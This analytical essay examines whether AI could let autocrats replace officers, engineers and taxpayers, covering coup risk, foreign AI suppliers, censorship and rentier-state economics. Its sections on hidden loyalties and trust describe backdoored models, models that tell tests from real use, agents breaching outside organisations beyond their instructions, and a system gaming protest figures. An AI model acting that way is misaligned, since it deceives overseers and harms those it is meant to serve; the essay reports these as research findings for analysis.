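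Generals may be the officials a ruler would most like to do without. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* links the Chinese army's enthusiasm for AI to Xi Jinping's purges, arguing that he distrusts human commanders and hopes machines will make up for their absence. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the country's most senior officers. Their removal left the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, with only one of the six members Xi had appointed in 2022, and that member had never commanded troops in the field.

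The army's own newspaper takes a different position. According to the same essay, 45 of its articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 said explicitly that a human commander has the final say over operations that use AI. Its coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share containing such statements rose from about 5 percent to about 6 percent. These counts come from keyword searches and measure what the newspaper prints, not how the army makes decisions. The statements may reflect official doctrine or officers defending their jobs. The purges may also have more to do with corruption or personal rivalry than with AI. Still, Xi is probably a long way from doing without human commanders if even his own army insists in public that machines cannot replace them.

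### Coups against an automated ruler

Replacing soldiers with machines would protect a ruler from mutinies by his soldiers, but it could make it easier for a few people near the top to overthrow him. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup has to get human soldiers to cooperate. Forethought describes four ways in which AI could make this unnecessary:

- A person whom the military machines obey orders them to seize power.
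- Someone, most likely at the company that built the AI, has given it a hidden loyalty to himself.
- A hacker takes control of some of the machines and disables others.
- A small group with exclusive access to advanced AI quickly builds an armed force in secret.

The first three work only if the state has already deployed such machines. None requires control of the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept the rest from intervening.

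A sitting dictator could use the first method to remove the remaining limits on his power, but plotters could also use any of the four against him. He is at risk because a plot would need so few people. If each person a plotter approaches has a 10 percent chance of reporting him, a plot that needs ten commanders has only about a 35 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs two people with access to the machines' command system has an 81 percent chance. The ruler could watch those two people closely, but he would also have to trust whoever was watching them.

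A dictator who automated his guard might reduce the danger from popular uprisings but increase the danger from insiders, which has historically been greater.

Rulers know how to divide their armed forces so that no one else can use them all, and they could do the same with machines. One supplier might build robots for the palace guard and another for the riot police, with separate commanders. Forethought urges democracies to take similar precautions by buying military AI from several providers and making sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup, though a dictator would want to exempt himself from that limit.

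However a ruler arranges command of his machines, he has to accept some risk. If he lets each of three trusted men give orders alone, he has three potential coup leaders. If all three have to agree, any one of them can stop him from using the machines when he needs them most. He could keep the only key himself, but then nobody could give orders if he had a stroke, and everyone around him would have a strong motive to get the key. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem fable in which a king makes himself and his whole capital into a single machine so that no one is left to betray him, but when he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him.

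All this assumes that the machines do obey, and that the engineers who maintain them do too. If they don't, he has further problems.

### Getting there

The ruler may be in the most danger while he is introducing the machines, because the men he plans to replace still have their weapons. Svolik argues that the only real protection a ruler's allies have is the threat to replace him. They would lose that protection once his machines could defeat them, so they would have reason to object to the first robot battalion, even if he promised to use it only to guard the border.

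The plan could provoke a coup, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an officer values keeping his position at 100 and losing it, by dismissal or after a failed coup, at 0. A coup has a 30 percent chance of success, so attempting one is worth 30 to him. If he expects to keep his position anyway, loyalty is worth 100 and he stays loyal. Then he learns that next year the ruler will have enough machines to dismiss him, and he puts his chance of keeping his position at 20 percent. Loyalty is now worth 20, so a coup is the better choice, even though it is no more likely to succeed than before.

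Dictators have had this problem with human guards. In Ghana in the 1960s, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard regiment with Soviet help. Regular officers resented its better treatment and feared that it would displace them, and in 1966 the army and police overthrew him while he was abroad. The coup's leaders had other grievances, so the guard was probably only part of the reason.

The ruler with 100 units also faces a technical danger while he is partway through replacing humans with machines. With up to 40 machine units, he could stay in power even if all of them broke down, as long as every human unit stayed loyal. Once he has 60, he no longer needs the humans. Between those numbers he needs both, so either a mutiny or a software fault could bring him down. With 50 machine units, he can survive the defection of 80 percent of his human units if all the machines work. If half the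 machines fail, he needs 35 of his 50 human units and can lose only 30 percent of them, compared with 40 percent before he bought any machines.

The ruler could try to make the change look harmless by introducing the machines as aids to his officers, as the Chinese army's newspaper presents them, and by continuing to pay the officers after they had little left to do. Or he could wait for a crisis. Forethought expects war, or the threat of it, to lead governments to deploy military AI with fewer safeguards, and officers who object to new weapons during a war can look disloyal. But a rushed deployment would also leave him relying on more untested machines to protect him from a mutiny.

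Assad in 2011 and Iran's rulers in 2026 would have been better placed than most to survive such a transition, because each had a core of loyal troops who could guard the machines while the rest of the army adjusted. Mubarak, who had no such force, had the most to gain from obedient machines in 2011, but his generals could probably have stopped him from getting them.

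## Whether a ruler could trust the machines and those who run them

Replacing soldiers and officials with machines would leave a ruler with fewer people to fear. But he would have to trust the engineers who maintain the machines, the companies that supply them and the machines themselves.

### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier argue that for the foreseeable future AI systems will need a small staff of engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them. They call them the "new digital praetorians", after the guard that protected Roman emperors and in the second century auctioned the empire to the highest bidder. The engineers' work is too technical for a dictator to evaluate. They choose which information reaches him and which threats the system flags, and they could change either without anyone in the palace noticing.

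When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects that in a future revolt, such warnings will arrive through software that sorts intercepted messages and camera footage. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours or make a recognition system fail. They would not have to attack the ruler themselves, just as Nero's guard brought him down by abandoning him for a rival.

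Russia already grants its IT specialists special favours to keep them in the country. They began leaving after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the Kremlin responded by deferring their conscription, exempting their companies from taxes and subsidising their mortgages. When Putin ordered mobilisation seven months later, IT workers received full waivers. Gunitsky argues that a regime has to hold on to all its engineers, even though one AI system needs only a few, because it can't know in advance which ones it will need and can't train replacements quickly. This fits the theory of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that a ruler must give supporters more when few others could replace them.

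These favours are good evidence that the Kremlin found its programmers hard to replace, but they only weakly suggest that programmers could bring it down. Banks, telephone companies and arms factories needed them too, and much of the programmers' bargaining power came from being able to leave the country. Unlike the original praetorians, they were also unarmed. An engineer who hides a revolt from the ruler still needs rebels strong enough to take advantage of it. He is much more dangerous if the machines he maintains are armed, because he might then be able to stage the kind of coup Forethought describes.

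The ruler could have engineers check one another. He might require two of them to approve every change to the software, and have teams in rival agencies analyze the same intercepted messages. If one team delayed its alerts, the other's would still arrive on time. But if one team reported a revolt and the other called it a false alarm, he would have to decide which to believe, and he still couldn't judge their work himself.

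AI that maintained itself would let a ruler dismiss most of the engineers who run it. Gunitsky says that a prominent AI researcher told him in the summer of 2026 that systems would soon run without people. That has not happened even at Anthropic, where people still supervised Claude's research work in August. Partial automation could make the ruler's problem worse. If he cut 200 engineers to five, those five could conspire more easily, and each would be harder to replace. With no engineers, he would have only the system's own reports of what it was doing.

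### China, Russia and the Gulf

Most autocracies cannot build the best AI systems, so some of the people running the systems that protect their rulers will be foreigners. Even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build the leading models, although the government can put far more pressure on their managers than it could on a foreign supplier's.

| | Chips | Models | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
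| China | Makes its own, but they are less advanced than the best American designs, which the United States restricts | Private Chinese companies build them, some months behind the best American ones | Mostly at home |
| Russia | Imports advanced chips, often through third countries because of sanctions | Domestic companies build them, partly on Chinese open models | At home |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Buy American chips that need US export licences | Build some of their own and rent the best from American companies | At home, with American companies running some of the largest sites |

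China's weak point is chips, because it cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from a single Dutch company. If the United States cut off all its technology, China's existing models would keep running, though better ones might arrive more slowly. Russia is in a weaker position because it has no factory that can make advanced chips. Its leading internet company, Yandex, said in 2025 that it had trained one of its main models starting from a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba.

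The Gulf monarchies can afford the best chips and models but need American permission to get them. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the UAE is building in Abu Dhabi, so companies subject to American law will run much of the hardware behind the country's AI plans.

A ruler can avoid renting AI by using an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers set in training, so anyone with enough chips can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy he already has, but he has to accept a model somewhat behind the best available. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated in December 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind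 the best closed ones.

Both estimates only approximate the lag of Chinese open-weight models, because Epoch's includes closed Chinese models and the institute's includes open models from other countries. They also predate the American models released in mid-2026, so the gap may have changed. A six-month lag would hardly matter to a secret police force that wants to read citizens' messages. It would matter more to a government trying to hack a country with newer models, because that country's defenders might already have found and fixed the flaws the attacker's older models would reveal.

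### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most advanced models. These were Mythos 5, which was available only to selected users, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

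The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen demonstrated found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, warns that the government could still switch the models off again whenever it sees fit.

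The legal reasoning behind the order could matter more to foreign governments than its duration. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by lawyers at Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. Its June order treated remote access to a model as an export. An Anthropic customer has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its authority. If the department's interpretation stands, hosting an American model in Abu Dhabi would offer little protection, because the United States could require foreigners to get a licence to use it anywhere.

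The order affected allies and American customers too, and was not aimed at dictators. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a ruler using one of those would have lost nothing. But a police force that relied on Fable would have lost access in one evening, without knowing for how long. The controls lasted 18 days, about as long as protesters took to bring down Mubarak in 2011.

Suppliers themselves can also refuse work. Bove reports that Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Department of Defense then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A company that refuses its own country's military might also refuse a foreign secret police force. Like officers who refuse to shoot, it would be refusing to help with repression, but the ruler could not arrest its managers.

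However, Gunitsky observes that rulers have long hired foreigners to protect themselves from coups. The Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard. In 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts, and Bahrain has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Like these foreigners, an American AI company has no local base and no relatives in rival factions. But the company answers to the US government, whereas the Varangians had no protector other than the emperor. Renting AI may therefore reduce the danger of a palace coup while giving Washington more leverage. For Gulf monarchies that already depend on American military protection, the added risk may be fairly small. They could reduce it further by renting the best models for ordinary work and using a downloaded Chinese model for the police.

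### Why punishment may not work

A ruler controls his officers with pay, promotion and the threat of prison, but an AI system has no salary to lose or family to worry about. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) argues that sanctions neither motivate autonomous AI nor affect it, and that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to this as any others. He expects AI to become a source of power that rivals the state.

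Veitch's argument is legal theory, and it applies better to courts than to dictators. A court that can't punish a program may have no other remedy, but a ruler can cut the power to a data centre he owns. Veitch also discusses AI agents that run on decentralised networks, which would be much harder to shut down. A ruler who wants to stay in control has an obvious reason not to use such agents for policing.

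An AI might be safer for a ruler than a human general because it lacks ordinary human motives. No one can win its support by promising it a ministry, and it has no relatives whose missed promotions could lead it to rebel. However, an AI that pursued some goal of its own, or misunderstood the ruler's, might act against him without any of these motives, and then he could not buy it off.

When developers "reward" an AI during training, they adjust the model so that behaviour they rate highly becomes more common. This differs from paying an employee because, if training works, the system behaves well without expecting anything in return. If it works only in situations like those used in training, promising a reward later will not help. A system trained to reduce reported protests in a province might settle disputes over unpaid wages or block the reports, and the ruler would see the same falling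 figures either way.

Developers with far more expertise than most governments have had trouble keeping AI within its instructions. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI's technical report in August concluded that its agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Neither company had authorised these attacks. They are evidence that agents can overstep their instructions, but not that the agents were loyal to someone else. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks that China may be dangerously overconfident about controlling the technology, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*

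### Hidden loyalties

A system with a hidden loyalty would serve the ruler in tests and in daily work, but favour someone else when it mattered. An engineer, a supplier or a foreign intelligence service might have built the loyalty in. During a struggle over the succession, for example, the system might show a rival the ruler's plans. Unlike a disloyal general, the system would not have to recruit anyone, so the ruler's informers might have nothing to report. If it helped to train the system that replaced it, that system might have the same loyalty.

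In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. They trained the model to pursue one and asked four teams, who did not know what it was, to investigate. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

This suggests that rulers who rent AI are less able to find a hidden loyalty in it than rulers who build their own. China could demand the weights and training data from its own companies. The UAE might be able only to question an American company's closed model, as the fourth team did. Someone who downloads an open model gets the weights but often not the data. Even the successful teams were looking for something the researchers had deliberately put there, an advantage a ruler might lack. Finding a hidden loyalty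 would also not remove it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported in 2024 that standard safety training failed to remove hidden behaviour they had built into models.

### The party line

Some rulers also want AI to repeat official positions. DeepSeek's model follows Chinese policy on Taiwan and the 1989 events at Tiananmen Square (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*). This may help the regime control what the public reads, but a ruler who relies on the same model may get worse answers.

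Jennifer Pan and Xu, whose study of the Golden Shield system appears above, asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. In their 2026 results, DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's refused 32 percent, while the American models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese models also censored more than the others when asked in English, so the censorship of Chinese-language text probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

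Political training may also affect technical work. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software. The code had serious security flaws 19 percent of the time when the request mentioned nothing sensitive, and 27 percent of the time when the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected an unintended side effect of political training but could not establish the cause. It tested only one Chinese model this way, so others may not have the problem. If they do, a Chinese official in Tibet might get less secure software from a Chinese model because he mentioned where he worked.

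Censorship seems to leave some of a model's abilities intact. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions it had previously avoided, and reported almost no change in its mathematics and reasoning scores. Perplexity was testing its own product, but its findings are compatible with the other results if censorship mainly harms answers on sensitive subjects. That would still be a problem for a ruler, because separatism, protest and his allies' corruption are some of the subjects he most needs to understand.

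Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that a leader's ideology shapes what machine learning measures and how officials interpret the results, so the data tend to confirm what he already believes. Voters and journalists can point out the error in a democracy, but in a dictatorship officials may share the ruler's prejudices, their algorithms may reproduce them, and people outside the government take a risk by correcting them.

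Farrell and colleagues cite Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a triumph of big data and AI. Xi later acknowledged that some officials had moved people from their rural homes into city apartments to improve the figures. The example shows how officials can mislead a ruler who relies on numbers, but they could have done this without AI. The essay was also written before ChatGPT's release, so it gives a plausible reason to expect biased AI advisers but does not measure the bias.

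The dictator's dilemma, in which people who fear a ruler hide the truth from him, may also affect how language models are trained. The people who rate a model's answers have careers to protect by flattering the ruler, even though the model does not. If they must choose between an answer that calls his war a mistake and one that calls it a qualified success, and they fear that their superiors will see their ratings, they will choose the second. The model will then learn to give more answers like it, and the ruler may believe these answers are impartial because he doesn't see how the raters' fear shaped them.

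A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself and give the public a censored one. Perplexity's experiment suggests that this would be fairly cheap. He could also ask downloaded copies of several foreign models the same question, so that no foreign company learned what worried him. But he would have to be willing to listen to their answers, and the models would still lack any facts that his officials had kept out of every record.

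### Testing, copying and replacing

A ruler can test an AI system's loyalty much more thoroughly than a general's. He can run 10,000 realistic simulations of a coup attempt with a system that commands his guard, which he can't do with a general. If the system obeys every time, he can be 95 percent confident that it would disobey in fewer than about three of every 10,000 similar situations.

Running more tests can help find rare faults, but only if the tests resemble the situations in which the faults appear. A fault that appears in one situation in a million would have only about a 1 percent chance of showing up in 10,000 random tests. Three million tests would find it about 95 percent of the time, and running that many might be affordable. But if the fault appears only in a real succession crisis, and the simulations are unlike one, even a billion tests could miss it. Developers have also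 reported that some models can distinguish tests from real use, and such models might behave better in tests than outside them.

Once a ruler finds an AI system he trusts, he can put a copy in every barracks, which he can't do with a loyal colonel. But the copies share their faults, so a fault that makes one disobey could make them all disobey at once. Human commanders can also rebel together, but they usually have to communicate first, which gives him a chance to catch them. He could use several unrelated systems instead, but he would need more engineers, suppliers and tests.

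AI is also easier to replace than a general. A ruler can switch off an AI system without provoking troops loyal to it, as he might by dismissing a popular general. If an update causes trouble, he can reinstall an earlier version, provided it doesn't have the same fault. Replacing the system becomes harder once it runs his police, tax office and palace guard, because switching it off would stop all three at once. He could keep a second system ready and authorise a few people to make the switch. Those people would protect him if the machines disobeyed, but they could also shut down his guard during a coup.

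## Whether a ruler would still need people's work and taxes

A ruler with obedient machines still has to pay for them, and most rulers get much of their money from people who work. Several writers argue that governments make concessions to ordinary people in large part because they need their work and taxes. If AI did most of the work, a ruler could tax the AI's owners instead and would have much less to fear from strikes.

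### From taxes to concessions

Early modern monarchs gave parliaments some of their authority in exchange for the power to raise new taxes. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, Ross (2004) asked whether modern governments face similar pressure. He found that higher taxes alone did not make countries more democratic, but taxes that rose relative to public services did. This suggests that people object more to poor value than to paying taxes. A ruler with another source of income can lower taxes, provide more services, or do both.

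Boucoyannis disputes this history, arguing that representative institutions failed where central power was weak and social groups had strong bargaining power. Scholars Strategy Network's *History Teaches That Taxing the Wealthy Gives Them a Stake* similarly argues that England's constitutional government grew out of a state strong enough to demand large contributions from its most privileged citizens. If this is right, a ruler's need for money does not produce concessions by itself, and ending that need might change less than the simple account suggests.

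In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to AI and extend it beyond taxes. States have also needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. They argue that dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan that invested in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. With AI, a ruler might get economic growth without educating the people who would later demand a vote. Unions would also lose leverage if employers could replace strikers with software.

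*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI can do their jobs. Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine compare such governments to rentier states, which live mainly off a resource such as oil. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply shares like these, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

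### What a strike would cost

Suppose a government collects $10 billion a month, 70 percent of it from taxes on labour, and that share falls to 20 percent as AI spreads. Wages could have collapsed, or AI revenue could have grown so much that the same amount of labour tax is now a small part of the total.

| Monthly revenue | Before AI | After AI, same total | After AI, larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
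| Labour taxes | $7 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| AI companies | $0 | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| Other sources | $3 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Left if a general strike stops all labour taxes | $3 billion | $8 billion | $28 billion |

Before AI, if the government spends $10 billion a month and has $14 billion in reserve, it can survive a general strike for two months. After AI, with the same total revenue, it can survive for seven months. In the last column, it still runs a surplus during the strike, unless it has already committed the extra money to soldiers' pay and subsidies.

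A strike could still hurt the government. The table includes only lost labour taxes, but a strike could also shut down data centres, which need electricity, cooling and repairs. In the middle column, a few hundred power workers could cost the government $5 billion a month this way, more than twice as much as everyone else's unpaid taxes.

Labour taxes are also a poor measure of how much a ruler needs his people. Personal income tax made up about 8 percent of China's tax revenue in 2024, not counting social insurance contributions, while value-added tax, which people pay indirectly when they buy things, made up almost 40 percent. When a Chinese worker loses her job, the government loses little income tax, but it also loses value-added tax because she buys less, and her former employer may sell less.

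### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

Scholars disagree about whether oil has the political effects that Drago and Laine's comparison requires. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tracked individual countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800. When a country came to rely more on natural resources, it did not tend to become more authoritarian. In many of their tests, resources even seemed to help democracy.

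Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that this was true only until about the 1970s. Before then, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the oil producers' rate, or five times their rate if the threshold is $500 per person.

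Andersen and Ross also criticise Haber and Menaldo for counting slight democratic gains in oil states as evidence against an oil curse. Countries without oil became much more democratic over the same period, so oil may still have held the oil states back.

Other things also changed around 1980, including the start of a debt crisis that weakened many dictatorships without oil. But evidence from countries with falling oil output supports the same conclusion. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* finds that 15 years after a country's output peaks, its democracy score is about nine percentage points higher than the earlier trend would predict. Most of this effect comes from countries whose output peaked after 1980, when governments were collecting more of the profits.

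Oil income probably helps dictatorships survive, but perhaps not mainly by weakening ordinary people. *Oil and autocratic regime survival* (Wright, Frantz and Geddes, 2015) finds that it makes a rival autocratic group less likely to overthrow the regime. Oil income also raises military spending, which may deter coups. If AI revenue worked the same way, it would first help a ruler by letting him pay his officers more.

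### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil income does not determine how a ruler treats his people. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

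Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the south, so he had a strong reason to spend oil money on the public. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI. He could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, and surveillance and cheap armed drones might prevent another revolt.

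Their argument about money therefore depends on an argument about force. A ruler who no longer needs his people's taxes but still fears them may behave like the sultan of Oman. He can safely neglect his people only if he also has enforcers, human or machine, who can put down a revolt.

Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil in two other ways. Oil states still need people to run the government and the army, whereas AI could replace many of them. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. A ruler living off AI would have less reason to prepare for a future without it.

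### Who would own the income

Most dictators don't own a leading AI company the way an oil state owns its oil. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people in a call centre at $10,000 a year each, and the government takes 20 percent of their wages, or $2 million. The firm replaces them with AI that it rents from an American company for $4 million a year. It saves $6 million, and if the government taxes that at 25 percent, it collects $1.5 million. The government now collects $500,000 less than before, and the country has 1,000 more unemployed people.

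If the government owned the AI supplier and the AI cost $1 million to run, the government would earn another $3 million. Its total income would be $4.5 million, more than twice what it used to collect from the workers. A country that rents its AI from abroad resembles an oil producer before the nationalisations of the 1970s, when foreign companies took most of the profit. China, with its own AI companies, would keep more of the profit, and the Gulf monarchies would be somewhere in between.

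Rulers would get less of the money from foreign-owned data centres, but foreign ownership could still help them stay in power. Lee (2021), in *Petro-friends*, argues that foreign ownership of a country's oil industry improves its leader's chances of survival and leads to more military interventions, presumably because foreign powers want to protect their investments. A foreign company with expensive data centres in Abu Dhabi might likewise want its home government to protect the local rulers.

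### Whether he could seize it

A ruler could try to seize AI companies or their data centres, as governments have seized oil companies. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nationalizing Natural Resources* discusses Paasha Mahdavi's argument that weak leaders are more likely than strong ones to nationalise such industries, because they want to consolidate power. They are most likely to do so after learning something that convinces them their contracts are unfair. A ruler who saw a foreign company's AI profits rise sharply while his own tax revenue fell might reach the same conclusion.

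But a seized data centre, unlike a seized oil field, loses value quickly because its chips age. The ruler would need the same engineers and foreign suppliers as before to keep it up to date. Without them, he might still have enough AI for his police, but he would struggle to earn much from selling an outdated service to customers who could buy a better one.

Taxing the companies might work better than seizing them, unless they and their staff can easily leave, as many of Russia's programmers did. As long as AI needs scarce engineers, some of the income will go to them instead of the ruler.

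A ruler also needs customers. A country can sell oil abroad even if its people are destitute, but an AI company that sells mainly at home needs buyers with money. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and rich individuals could trade with one another and leave everyone else out. That may be possible for the world as a whole, but a medium-sized country would probably have to export. Foreign firms may be reluctant to send data to a dictatorship's data centres, and sanctions could stop them from doing so.

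### Job losses in the short run

AI could endanger a regime long before it makes the ruler independent of his people. When AI replaces a worker, the government immediately loses the taxes on her wages. It may wait years for extra revenue from AI, because companies still paying for data centres may report little profit.

Veitch argues that this is especially dangerous for authoritarian governments, because many justify their rule by delivering growth instead of winning elections. If AI makes large numbers of people redundant, these governments will have more disaffected citizens to manage. He offers this as a prediction, without employment data.

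*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* argues that AI will weaken opposition to dictators by shrinking the middle class, since AI has so far threatened office work more than manual work. But the essay says China's middle class supports the Communist Party partly because it fears that political change would endanger its economic position. A software engineer who has already lost a job to AI has less to fear from such change. The party could therefore lose support from a shrinking middle class before the opposition weakens.

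Chinese officials have begun to treat AI as a danger to jobs as well as a source of growth:

- In the summer of 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan complained that Baidu's driverless taxis were taking their customers, and a local taxi company asked the authorities to limit them.
- In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027. The same document told officials to assess the risks to employment and favour innovation that creates jobs.
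- In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration case about a man whose employer had automated his work collecting map data. The panel ruled that adopting AI was not a legal ground for dismissing him.
- In January 2026 the labour ministry said that it would issue measures to deal with AI's effect on employment.

There is much less evidence that AI has already caused mass unemployment in China. Youth unemployment was high in June 2023, when few firms had AI that could replace a graduate. The National Bureau of Statistics put the rate for people aged 16 to 24 at 21.3 percent that month, using an older method that included students, and at 18.9 percent in August 2025, excluding students. A long property slump and record numbers of graduates probably explain more of this unemployment than AI does.

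The Chinese government can slow job losses by ordering state companies to keep their staff or by making dismissals harder. This would preserve support for a while but delay the savings that are supposed to pay for other spending.

### Buying consent

If AI does make a government richer, the government could pay people who lose their jobs. Suppose 20 million Chinese workers became unemployed and the government gave each 30,000 yuan a year. This would cost 600 billion yuan a year, or about 3.4 percent of the roughly 17.5 trillion yuan China collected in taxes in 2024. For 200 million people, the cost would be about a third of all tax revenue, so the government would need a large new source of income.

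Saudi Arabia did something similar with oil money in 2011. As uprisings spread through the Arab world, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion in new spending, including housing, higher benefits and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. Some Saudis protested, mostly members of the Shia minority, but there was no general uprising. The money was probably not the only reason, since the police also banned demonstrations and arrested activists.

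Cash may be a poor substitute for a career, especially for graduates who expected to gain social status. King Abdullah offered jobs as well as money, but an interior ministry that used AI for most of its work would have fewer useful jobs to offer. It could still create unnecessary jobs, as many governments already do.

### Independence in the long run

A ruler who gets through this period might end up with a population that is fairly comfortable but has little influence, an outcome similar to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People could have more money and better public services while the state depended on them less and less. They might not notice how much leverage they had lost until they wanted something the ruler did not want to give.

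Payments from the state could also make people easier to control. A worker fired for joining a protest may find another employer, but someone who lives on a government allowance has no other income if the ruler stops it. The ruler could threaten to cut off protesters one by one. If millions protested together, cutting them all off would save him money, but they would then have little to lose by continuing to protest.

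## Military and cyber power abroad

Autonomous AI could strengthen an authoritarian state abroad by putting fewer of its soldiers at risk, reducing how much coup-proofing weakens its army, tightening the ruler's command over operations, and carrying out cyberattacks that now need many experts. Democracies can build the same systems, and often better ones, so an authoritarian state gains on them mainly where AI fixes a weakness that democracies do not have.

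### Fewer soldiers at risk

When Putin called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country. His approval rating in polls by the independent Levada Center fell from 83 to 77 percent, and some respondents may have hidden their disapproval. Through 2025 he avoided a second large call-up and paid volunteers instead. In July 2024 he raised the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, and the city of Moscow offered another 1.9 million. Officials claim that more than 400,000 people a year signed contracts in 2024 and 2025. At 2 million roubles each, 400,000 recruits would cost 800 billion roubles, or about $10 billion, before wages.

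The Kremlin evidently thinks it is dangerous to send unwilling men to the front. Replacing infantry with machines would reduce that danger and save much of the money spent on soldiers. Machines might also be less of a threat to the government than soldiers returning from war. Many of the men Yevgeny Prigozhin led towards Moscow in his 2023 mutiny had been fighting for him in Ukraine.

Russia has used drones on an enormous scale, but its soldiers have still died in large numbers. Ukraine's air force counted more than 50,000 long-range Russian drones in 2025, roughly five times as many as the year before. By the end of that year, the BBC and the Russian outlet Mediazona had confirmed the names of almost 160,000 Russian dead. Drones can kill the soldiers in a trench more easily than they can hold the trench afterwards, and by most estimates Ukrainian drones now cause most Russian casualties.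 Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes a visit to Ukraine in 2024, reports that most drones on both sides still had human pilots. More autonomous drones would need fewer pilots, but this might not reduce Russian deaths much, because most of the dead were infantry.

Democracies may gain more than dictatorships from replacing soldiers with machines. Putin has stayed in power despite casualties that would probably have brought down an elected government, while the United States announced its withdrawal from Somalia in 1993 after 18 of its soldiers died in one battle. A leader who can already survive heavy casualties politically gains less from avoiding them. The exceptions are autocracies with few citizens. In 2015 a single missile in Yemen killed more than 50 soldiers from the United Arab Emirates, which has only about a million citizens. Machines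 could let a rich monarchy of that size fight wars that it could otherwise staff only by hiring foreigners.

### Armies built to prevent coups

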